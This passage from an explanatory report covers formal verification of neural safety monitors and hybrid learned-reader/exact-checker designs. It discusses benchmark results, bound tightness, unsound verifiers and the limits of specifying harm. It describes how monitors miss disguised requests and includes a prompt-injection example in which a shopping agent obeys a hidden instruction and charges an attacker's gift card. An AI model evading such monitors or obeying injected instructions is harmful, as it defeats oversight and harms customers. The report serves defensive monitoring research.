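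The best public measure of verifiers is VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 main sets of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the previous round had 8 teams and 16 main sets. Each tool runs on one rented machine, with at most one GPU, and has between 20 seconds and about 20 minutes per problem.

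Many of the problems involve checking whether a small change to an input can alter a classification. Others involve checking whether an output stays within a range, whether it rises when an input rises, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 46 per cent. The table gives the winner's results on six sets.

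| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 | about 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 seconds |
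| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | about 20 minutes |

The overall score depends on which problems people submit, and the sentence filters alone make up almost a third of them. But the share of problems the winner solved in the Transformer and CIFAR-100 sets understates what it can do, because their designers removed problems that a basic method could already solve.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems undecided on Transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG-16 result covers only 18 local properties, each about small changes to one photograph.

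### Text classifiers and Transformers

The sentence filters, from a benchmark called safeNLP, are the closest thing in the competition to a safety monitor. One detects when users ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other detects medical questions. Their designers suggest using verified models like these to screen inputs to a larger language model.

The designers built each problem from a sentence that the filter should recognise. They generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters or words and by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They then used an existing language model to turn each variant into a vector, which they reduced to 30 numbers. The specification requires the filter to recognise every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants' vectors. The filter is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

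Both leading tools settled each of the 1,080 problems within 20 seconds. They proved only 39 per cent of the properties and found counterexamples to the rest, even though the designers had trained the filters against attacks inside such boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. Like proofs about a guardrail's final layer, these proofs also do not cover the language model that turns sentences into vectors.

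Verifying that language model would mean verifying a Transformer. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first algorithm for this, with much tighter bounds than plain intervals give. Transformers are difficult to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all change with the input, while an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers. To update one token, an attention head multiplies a query vector from that token with a key vector from every token it attends to, which gives a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to compute a weighted average of further vectors.

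Suppose one coordinate q of the query and one coordinate k of the key both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes bound their product from above:

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3, and the 2020 algorithm always uses the first. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two planes and adjusts the blend for each product, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

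They tested this on classifiers with one to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, they looked for the largest change to one word's vector that provably does not change the verdict. The new bounds were about as good as the old ones with one layer, but with six layers they certified changes up to 3.6 times as large.

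The gain grows with depth because the bounds get looser with each layer. Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's bounds, so they include combinations of values that can't occur together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect in ordinary networks when they had to use intervals for some of CROWN's internal steps. The final bounds matched CROWN's for a network with two layers, but were off by up to 6 with four layers and by almost 800 with six.

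Softmax also loosens the bounds, because every attention weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound that can be computed from the ranges of the scores alone. In the worst case every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations to check for K tokens. Sorting the tokens by how much they help or hurt the verdict reduces this to K + 1. For small models that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the bound raised the share of images certified against pixel changes of up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 20 to 78 per cent. For models that distinguish all ten digits, it raised the share from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

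The method also certified fewer cases as inputs grew longer. On synthetic attention problems, it certified 18 per cent of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7 per cent with 16, and none with 32 or more, whereas a monitor may have to read thousands. Looser bounds explain only part of this fall. The average gap between the proved bound and the best attack grew from 0.46 to 0.54, while the margin that the attacks left shrank from about 0.25 to 0.01.

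A tighter bound needs information about how the scores vary together, which makes the problem hard. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query can vary and each token lies in a box. Finding it is feasible when the query is fixed or when an attacker can only choose replacement tokens from a list. Ataei's method gave tighter bounds than CROWN on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, each bound covers a single head, not the whole model.

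Ataei also points out that existing Transformer verifiers come with no guarantee of how loose their bounds are, so when a proof fails, a developer can't tell whether the monitor is fragile or the bounds are too loose. The choice of input set can matter as much as the method. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines two heads in a very small language model. The analysis could not tell the heads apart when the input set was a ball of nearby vectors, but it could when the set was built from actual paraphrases.

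Researchers have seldom verified Transformers in the form people use. The competition's vision Transformers have two or three layers, use a simpler kind of normalisation, and are about 60 per cent accurate on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. Liu and colleagues also simplified the normalisation in their sentiment models. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) finds the smallest successful attack exactly, but for models that replace softmax with a function suited to an optimisation solver.

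### Training networks to be easier to verify

Certified training changes the network so that the verifier's bounds become tighter. For each training image, the program propagates intervals for all permitted changes and computes the worst loss they allow. Minimising this loss directly tends to produce inaccurate networks, because intervals overstate the danger. A method called MTL-IBP therefore minimises

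(1 − w) × (loss under the best attack found) + w × (loss according to the interval bounds),

where w lies between 0 and 1. The attack understates the true worst case and the intervals overstate it.

Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. Their co-organiser Konstantin Kaulen contributed them to the competition. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted change alters the answer. The first column gives the largest permitted change to each pixel, on a scale of 255 steps.

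| Task and permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
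| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object. Protecting a network against changes of 2 steps, which people can barely see, lowers its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and protecting it against 8 steps lowers it by almost 40. A monitor that misclassified 15 per cent of ordinary traffic would be useless. Text monitors might lose less accuracy, but the large-spread tree ensembles lost accuracy for much the same reason.

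The first two rows also show that extra capacity can make verification harder. The wide network is more accurate but has fewer certified images and more than twice as many undecided ones. It may still be the more robust network, since some of the undecided images could be safe.

*Randomized smoothing* works with a network of any size because it never looks inside it. A developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and uses the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the network gives its most common answer with probability p > ½, then no change to the input shorter than

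R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The reason is that a short shift moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps the new one.

Developers have to estimate p by sampling, so the result holds with a stated confidence and is not a strict proof. It applies to the majority vote, not the original network, and taking that vote requires running the network many times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

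Noise also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, their smoothed network classified 67 per cent of images correctly, against about 76 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. They certified 49 per cent against changes of length 0.5. They needed four times as much noise to certify 12 per cent against changes of length 3, and this cut ordinary accuracy to 44 per cent. Later work reduced the loss of accuracy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the noise with an image-generating model before classification and certified 71 per cent at length 0.5.

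Smoothing might therefore suit a large neural monitor better than the other methods. But developers can't add bell-curve noise directly to words, so they have to add noise to the words' vectors or replace words at random. The guarantee covers only small movements of the vectors or a limited number of replacements, and a paraphrased request can exceed either limit while keeping the same meaning.

### What easily bounded networks cannot represent

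Certified training may cost accuracy because training methods are still crude, or because accurate networks with tight bounds don't exist. Theory supports the second explanation at least in part. Suppose a monitor acts on the stronger of two warning signs, each between 0 and 1. It computes

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which never exceeds 1. But the linear bound on the ReLU gives x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5.

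Rearranging the units doesn't remove the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that no finite ReLU network can compute this maximum and also have exact bounds on every range of inputs, if the bounds treat one unit at a time. Interval analysis is even weaker. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove.

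According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but the known construction probably needs a network that grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. At any practical size, insisting on easy bounds therefore leaves a developer with a smaller range of functions. Branch-and-bound can recover some of what simple bounds lose, as it did in the worked example, but it takes more time. Training a network for easy verification involves the same kind of tradeoff as training a large-spread ensemble.

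### When a verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that came without a valid counterexample. Of the 1,135 such answers, 955 came from an unfinished tool called Agate, whose developer partly attributes them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winning tool gave one. These totals include both false proofs and faulty counterexamples, but only false proofs would make a monitor look safer than it is.

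The competition can't catch every false proof. If one tool claims a proof and another reports a violation, the proof stands unless the second tool supplies a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it for only two answers.

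Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision Transformers, while the winner proved 123. This may be a real advance, but the set's designers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, so Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier.

Some problem sets directly test whether verifiers are sound. One encodes logical formulas whose answers the designers already know. Another contains counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. It builds on work by Zhou and colleagues, who used hidden counterexamples to find bugs in leading verifiers.

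Even a verifier without bugs can give a wrong answer if it ignores rounding. Szász and colleagues built artificial networks to cause such errors, but ordinary networks can have the same problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs to a trained image classifier that violated robustness claims from a supposedly exact verifier. These inputs lay very close to the boundary between two answers, where a tiny rounding error decides the outcome.

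The competition's organisers have struggled with rounding too. Their earlier rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input range, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. In 2026 they required every input to satisfy the specification exactly and specified which software must run the network. Results are now repeatable, but a borderline case could still come out differently on other software.

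A developer can reduce these risks. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses the same definition to run a network and to bound its outputs, so users don't have to trust a separate translation between the two. Some verifiers can also write out a proof for an independent program to check. The competition doesn't yet require this, so many of its "proofs" come without a certificate that users can check.

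### The size of today's monitors

Companies rarely publish the size of the monitors around their best models, but openly released monitors give an idea. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, about 87 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 800 times as many as TinyBERT, the language model with about 14.5 million parameters that Liu and colleagues verified against changes to one word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

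Memory is one obstacle. In the usual 32-bit format, Llama Guard 4's weights alone would take 48 gigabytes, twice the memory of the largest GPU in the competition, and CROWN also has to store large matrices of coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds. More GPUs could allow a verifier to run on a monitor with billions of parameters, but they would not tighten the bounds. In Transformers, the bounds are already loose after a few layers, and language models of this size have dozens.

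A linear probe only partly avoids the problem. Its own worst case is easy to compute, but a proof about prompts would also have to cover the model it monitors, which is usually larger than any separate monitor.

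## The case for joining a learned reader to an exact checker

Nobody can yet verify a neural monitor with billions of parameters from end to end, but a developer can split the monitor's work in two. A learned model, the reader, turns a text or an agent's behaviour into a few defined true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "the request concerns a toxin" or "the customer confirmed the refund". An exact procedure, the checker, then applies fixed rules to the predicates. Only the checker is verified, so the reader can be any size.

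The malware detector MalSets splits the work in a similar way. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that neural systems need symbolic checks, points out that a sound program accepts only what its rules allow, even when a language model has translated the claim into a formal language. If a second language model does the checking instead, it has some probability of accepting a false claim.

### Weighted rules over learned judgements

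*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) presents a monitor of this kind for prompts and answers. Its readers are existing classifiers, which estimate the probability that a text is unsafe overall and that it belongs to each of several categories, such as self-harm. Rules link these labels. For example, instructions for self-harm imply self-harm, and self-harm implies unsafe. Each rule's weight sets how strongly it counts.

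The checker considers every combination of true and false values. If pᵢ is the readers' probability for predicate i, each combination scores

∏ (pᵢ if predicate i is true, 1 − pᵢ if it is false) × exp(total weight of the rules it obeys).

The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all combinations.

Suppose the readers give self-harm a probability of 0.8 but unsafe only 0.4, and the rule that self-harm implies unsafe has weight 2. Three of the four combinations satisfy the rule, so the checker multiplies their scores by e² ≈ 7.4. The fourth, self-harm but not unsafe, keeps its score of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two unsafe combinations score 2.96 out of a total of 4.32, so the probability of unsafe rises from 0.40 to 0.68. It rises because the readers rated self-harm more likely than unsafe, which conflicts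 with the rule.

With n predicates there are 2ⁿ combinations. Kang and Li also built a faster version, a form of probabilistic circuit, that groups related categories and covers only the combinations within each group. It took 6 per cent as long as the full version and performed about as well, though its answers are exact only for the simplified model.

On six test sets, Kang and Li scored monitors from 0 to 1 by how well they separated unsafe texts from safe ones. R²-Guard averaged 0.869. Without the rules, the same readers averaged 0.816 when the highest category score decided the verdict, and the best single classifier averaged 0.776. The rules therefore improved the separation, and they took about a tenth of a second per text.

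R²-Guard also caught 99 per cent of harmful prompts carrying attack strings, compared with 75 per cent for the highest-score method. However, that test used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and contained only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the rules would push a harmless prompt over the threshold, as the rule in the example did when it raised a score from 0.40 to 0.68.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies weighted rules to agents that use websites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracts rules from laws and company handbooks, splits vague ones into simpler ones and merges duplicates. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and works out whether each predicate in them is true. To do this, it can search the agent's history, ask a small trained model a yes-or-no question, call a moderation service or run code. A program then checks which rules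 the action would break.

Once every predicate has a value, only two possibilities remain: the agent acts or it doesn't. If A is the total weight of the rules obeyed when it acts, and B the total when it doesn't, then

P(act) = eᴬ/(eᴬ + eᴮ).

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least ε, a threshold the user chooses. Suppose ε is −0.1, and a rule of weight 2 requires the owner's confirmation before the agent deletes an account. Without confirmation, A = 0 and B = 2, so the difference is −0.76 and ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. But if a rule of weight 3 also requires the agent to delete expired accounts, and this account has expired, then A = 3 and B = 2, the difference is +0.46, and ShieldAgent allows the deletion without confirmation.

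The arithmetic is exact, but with soft rules like these nobody can prove that the agent will never delete an account without confirmation. Chen and colleagues chose soft rules because some of the extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms. Training sets each rule's weight from examples of safe and unsafe actions.

The ShieldAgent paper reports a test of the system on about 3,000 records of a web agent at work, using two kinds of attack to make the agent break its rules. The table averages the results for the two attacks.

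| Monitor | Accuracy | False positive rate | Broken rules identified | Queries to GPT-4o | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt with the whole policy | 75% | 7.1% | 32% | 1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt per rule | 82% | 16.6% | 72% | 29 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier monitor | 83% | 12.5% | 63% | 14 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 4.8% | 90% | 10 | 32.5 |

The paper reports savings of 64.7 per cent in queries and 58.2 per cent in time, but only compared with using one prompt per rule. A single prompt containing the whole policy is less accurate, but needs a tenth of the queries and a fifth of the time.

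ShieldAgent also supervised a live agent, and the share of the agent's completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23 to 51 per cent on GitLab, a site for software projects, and from 68 to 81 per cent on a map site. About half the completed GitLab tasks still broke the policy.

### Translating text into logic

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a stricter hybrid called Automated Reasoning checks. It tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy, so it looks for false statements rather than harmful ones. It still provides useful evidence about hybrid monitors because its developers have measured how well the translation step works.

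Language models first translate the policy into a set of formal rules, M, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. A logic solver compares the three translations. If they disagree, the system reports that the text is ambiguous. If they agree, the verdict is

- *valid* if M and P imply C,
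- *invalid* if M and P imply that C is false,
- *satisfiable* if C could be either true or false,
- *impossible* if P contradicts M.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot wrongly answers that this isn't enough. The usual senior ticket costs $35.75, which is three-quarters of $50, less a 40 per cent discount, plus a $10 fee and 10 per cent tax. But visitors can pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of value and reduce the discount to 25 per cent. Using 15 credits brings the total to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable", whereas two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

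AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) both give the company's own figure of up to 99 per cent accuracy. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report "soundness" above 99 per cent. They define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent.

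Their test had 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 concerned valid answers and 558 concerned answers that the checker should not have approved.

| Checker | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved | "Soundness" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three matching translations | 10 | 15% | 99.4% | 42% |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 28% | 98.4% | 50% |
| Three language-model judges in agreement | 30 | 32% | 98.2% | 53% |
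| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 55% | 97.1% | 67% |

The full system made the fewest wrong approvals of the four, but 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong. It failed to approve 85 per cent of the valid answers. An and colleagues consider this acceptable because a chatbot can revise an answer or pass the customer to a person. In a test on real businesses' policies, three rounds of revision guided by the solver's feedback raised the share of answers judged valid from 9 to 46 per cent. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

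Requiring the three translators to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If their errors had been independent, it would have cut them to less than one. The translators share the same machine-written rules, and an ambiguous sentence can mislead all of them in the same way. For example, Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* describes a benefit for people with contracts for at least 0.2 of full-time hours. A worker who claims to spend "20% of my time at work" may or may not have such a contract. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, call translation into logic a longstanding challenge for both humans and machines.

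Human review of the rules can help. After reviewers spent several hours on the rules for an airline's refund policy, the checker's wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, and the share of valid answers it approved rose from 25 to 45 per cent. But the test contained only 18 answers that the checker should have rejected, and the reviewers had run some of the tests while correcting the rules. Even if every test had been new to the reviewers, zero wrong approvals in 18 cases would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 15 per cent.

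AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits that would matter for a monitor: the checks don't protect against manipulated inputs, may fail to evaluate encoded text, and report problems without blocking anything. A valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. A student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might pass the check, because the policy may have no variable for whether the note is fake.

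### Proofs about an agent's actions

A checker for an agent's tool calls depends less on a learned reader, because each call already has a fixed form, with a tool name and arguments. Companies can already buy such checkers. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each call against rules stored outside the agent's code before the tool runs.

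*LEANGUARD* (2026) writes such rules in Lean, the proof language that TorchLean uses. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output, and a shopping agent obeys it by charging a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, while guarded agents made none. This was guaranteed, because the same rules define a forbidden call and block it. The agents' success at their tasks did not change significantly. When agents were told which rule they had broken and given a hint, the number of actions they recovered rose from 34 to 48.

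Some rules concern sequences of calls. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan before the agent starts, including whether every possible run obeys the policy. *Tether* (2026) proves that one policy preserves seven safety properties, however many actions the agent takes. Such properties can include keeping secret data from the agent. *Tether* also notes that writing a realistic policy is tedious and error-prone.

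These proofs assume that the software around the agent enforces the rules correctly. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove this for PocketFlow, a small framework that passes a model's chosen actions to tools. They believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, meaning a proof of its behaviour from its code and a specification.

They assume nothing about the AI. The proof treats it as a source that may choose any permitted type of action, with any arguments, at every step. It then compares an abstract model of the framework with the logic of the program:

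1. The model and the program start in matching states.
2. For any action, each step the program takes matches a step of the model.
3. If the model's step is safe, the program's matching step is safe too.

The Dafny verifier also checks that the model is safe for every sequence of actions, and it follows by induction that the program is safe too. For PocketFlow, "safe" means that the agent reads files only in its workspace, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. Because the proof covers every action the AI could choose, it holds even if the AI is more capable or is trying to cause harm.

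The theorem covers only effects that pass through PocketFlow's four types of action. If the agent can reach the network some other way, or exploit a bug in the operating system, the proof doesn't apply. Moon and Varshney also warn that allowing an action as general as "run any command" would remove most of the guarantee. Nor does the theorem cover deception or manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. An agent could stay in its workspace, use only approved tools and still write a fraudulent email.

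The proof also depends on a good specification. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. In one test, the template had no field for the effect that mattered, and the model left a similar field empty, so the safety condition held only because there was nothing to check. The specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and Dafny verified it.

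### A solver and a language model on the same task

A frontier model can sometimes match an exact checker at finding violations. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares a solver with GPT-5.5 on 832 sets of medical rules, of which 612 violated a stated safety property. One property forbids the rules from recommending two drugs that are dangerous together.

| Method | Violations found, of 612 | Safe sets wrongly flagged, of 220 | Time per set |
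|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

When the solver clears a set of rules, it has proved that no patient in the range covered can trigger the violation. The evidence for a clearance by GPT-5.5 is its record on similar sets, and even a perfect record on 612 violations is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.5 per cent on sets from the same source.

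The design limits what the study shows about monitors. The researchers wrote most of the rules themselves and gave both methods finished logical rules, so neither had to interpret a conversation or a patient's notes. They did not test any deployed guardrail. The study therefore supports using an exact checker in a hybrid but doesn't test the learned reader. It also weakens one argument for the checker, since at this scale a language model found as many violations as the solver, whose advantages were proof, speed and cost.

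The researchers also found a bug in their verifier, which had briefly reported a property as proved when the solver timed out. They fixed the bug, and no wrong solver verdicts remained in the results.

### The checker inherits the reader's errors

The exact checker in a hybrid monitor can act only on the learned reader's output. Suppose the checker applies a rule that flags every request for instructions to make a toxin, but the reader fails to identify 50 of every 1,000 such requests. A valid proof can guarantee that the checker flags every request the reader identifies, but the monitor still misses the other 50.

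Rules with several predicates can add to the problem. Suppose the reader judges separately whether a request concerns a toxin and whether it asks for production steps. It misses each predicate 5 per cent of the time and wrongly reports each in 1 per cent of harmless requests. The results below are for a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, assuming that the errors are independent and that neither predicate is true of any harmless request.

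| The rule flags a request if the reader reports | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one particular predicate | 50 | 9,990 |
| both predicates | 98 | 100 |
| either predicate | 2 or 3 | 19,880 |

Changing the rule only trades one kind of error for the other, much as moving a classifier's threshold does. The last two rows also hold only if errors on the two predicates are independent, but a request disguised well enough to hide one predicate will often hide the other.

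Weighted rules have the same problem. If disguised wording leads R²-Guard's readers to assign a probability of 0.1 to both "self-harm" and "unsafe", the rule from the earlier example raises the probability of "unsafe" only to 0.11.

Typed actions leave less for the learned reader to do, but some rules still depend on it. A refund rule may require the customer's consent, which someone or something has to find in the conversation. *ActGov* (2026) describes a checker that decides from a short record of the agent's history instead of the history itself. The checker therefore gives the same verdict to any two histories that produce the same record, even if only one is dangerous.

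Translation errors can also enter earlier, when someone turns a written policy into formal rules. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that an enforcement layer with "no judgment of its own" will carry out a policy's defects exactly as written. The number of violations can also depend on how a clause is interpreted. One undefended agent broke the policy in 36.8 per cent of its state-changing calls under the more permissive reading of a clause about confirmation, and in a higher percentage under the stricter reading.

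### Auditing and changing the rules separately

Defenders of hybrids reply that splitting the monitor makes its errors easier to find and fix. Each decision leaves a record of the reader's predicates and the rules the checker applied, so a developer can tell which part failed. A neural classifier's weights offer no comparable explanation. For example, Automated Reasoning checks rejected a correct answer about a passenger who had been denied boarding, and identified a conflict between a rule refusing refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated and a rule granting them to anyone denied boarding. The language model had missed an exception elsewhere in the airline's policy, an error that a person could correct.

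A computer can also check all the rules before anyone uses them. AWS analyses each set of agent rules as a whole and rejects it if, for example, rules conflict or are redundant. The medical study encoded a published guideline on fevers in young infants and proved that the safety property held for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results. When the researchers left one blood test out of the rules, the solver found a case in which the faulty rules would send home a 22-day-old with a dangerous result. Such a check catches a mistake in the rules only if someone has stated the safety property correctly.

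The split also helps developers measure the reader. If a rule flags harm whenever all its predicates are true, the monitor can miss that harm only when the reader misses at least one predicate. The monitor's miss rate is therefore at most the sum of the reader's miss rates on each predicate, measured on the same harmful requests, whether or not the errors are independent. With three predicates at 5 per cent each, the limit is 15 per cent. The calculation is exact, but the 5 per cent figures come from testing.

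Changing a rule can be quick, since Dafny checked each path through PocketFlow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. When Anthropic decided that Fable 5.1 could search source code for vulnerabilities, a hybrid monitor might have needed only a new rule and a new proof, provided its learned reader already distinguished finding a vulnerability from exploiting it. Otherwise, developers would have had to train and test the reader on a new predicate, as Kang and Li did when they added a classifier for each new category of harm.

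## Can harm be specified precisely enough to prove anything about it?

Every proof about a monitor needs a precise description of the inputs that the proof covers. For an aircraft controller, engineers can describe them as ranges of speed and distance. A monitor's developer would like to cover every harmful prompt, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful texts from harmless ones. If someone had a formula that a computer could evaluate quickly, the developer could use it as the monitor. Researchers have therefore looked for sets of inputs that they can define exactly and that they hope overlap with the harmful ones.

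### From pixels to sentences

Researchers can prove things about an image classifier without defining what it recognizes, such as a stop sign. If a photograph shows a stop sign, so does every copy whose pixels have changed too little for people to notice. These copies form a small cube around the original, and a proof that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the cube covers an enormous number of real images.

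A small edit to a text can change its meaning. For example, replacing "detect" with "make" in a question about a poison turns a safety question into a request for a recipe.

One alternative is to list permitted word substitutions. If each of the 20 words in a request can take 5 forms, the list defines 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, variants. All of them are actual texts, and bound propagation can cover them together. But the list omits requests phrased in other ways, and substitutions can change a request's meaning.

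Another option is to use an encoder, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector, and prove something about every point in a small cube around that vector. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, call such proofs "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Very few points near a sentence's vector are the vectors of other sentences, so a proof can cover infinitely many points but only one sentence. Images don't have this problem, because every point near an image is also an image.

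### Boxes around paraphrases

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how serious this problem is. They used the same two tasks as the safeNLP filters, with 3,400 questions that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot and 989 medical questions. They drew regions around the questions' vectors and measured the share of regions in which a verifier could prove that the network recognises every point. They also measured the share of new rewordings, generated automatically from the same questions, whose vectors fell inside any region.

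They also tried paraphrase boxes like safeNLP's, each of which encloses the vectors of several versions of one question. If two versions have the vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 on the first axis and from 0.5 to 0.9 on the second. The box also contains (0.2, 0.5), which may not be the vector of any sentence.

| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
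|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each question | 89% | 2% | 98% | 0.1% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0% | 38% | 5% | 28% |
| Box around each question's paraphrases | 2% | 48% | 50% | 29% |
| One box around all the questions | 0% | 51% | 0% | 37% |

The tiny cubes were easy to verify but contained almost no new sentences, with only 10 of 11,209 rewordings for the medical questions. The paraphrase boxes did better than cubes of similar size. With stronger verifiers and networks trained against attacks inside the boxes, the share of boxes verified rose to 45 per cent for robot questions and 88 per cent for medical ones.

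The figures for rewordings are generous, however. The rewordings came from the same questions as the boxes, through similar automatic edits, so someone who asks one of those questions in a new way may well produce a vector outside every box. Rewordings also count as inside even if the verifier couldn't prove anything about the box they fell in.

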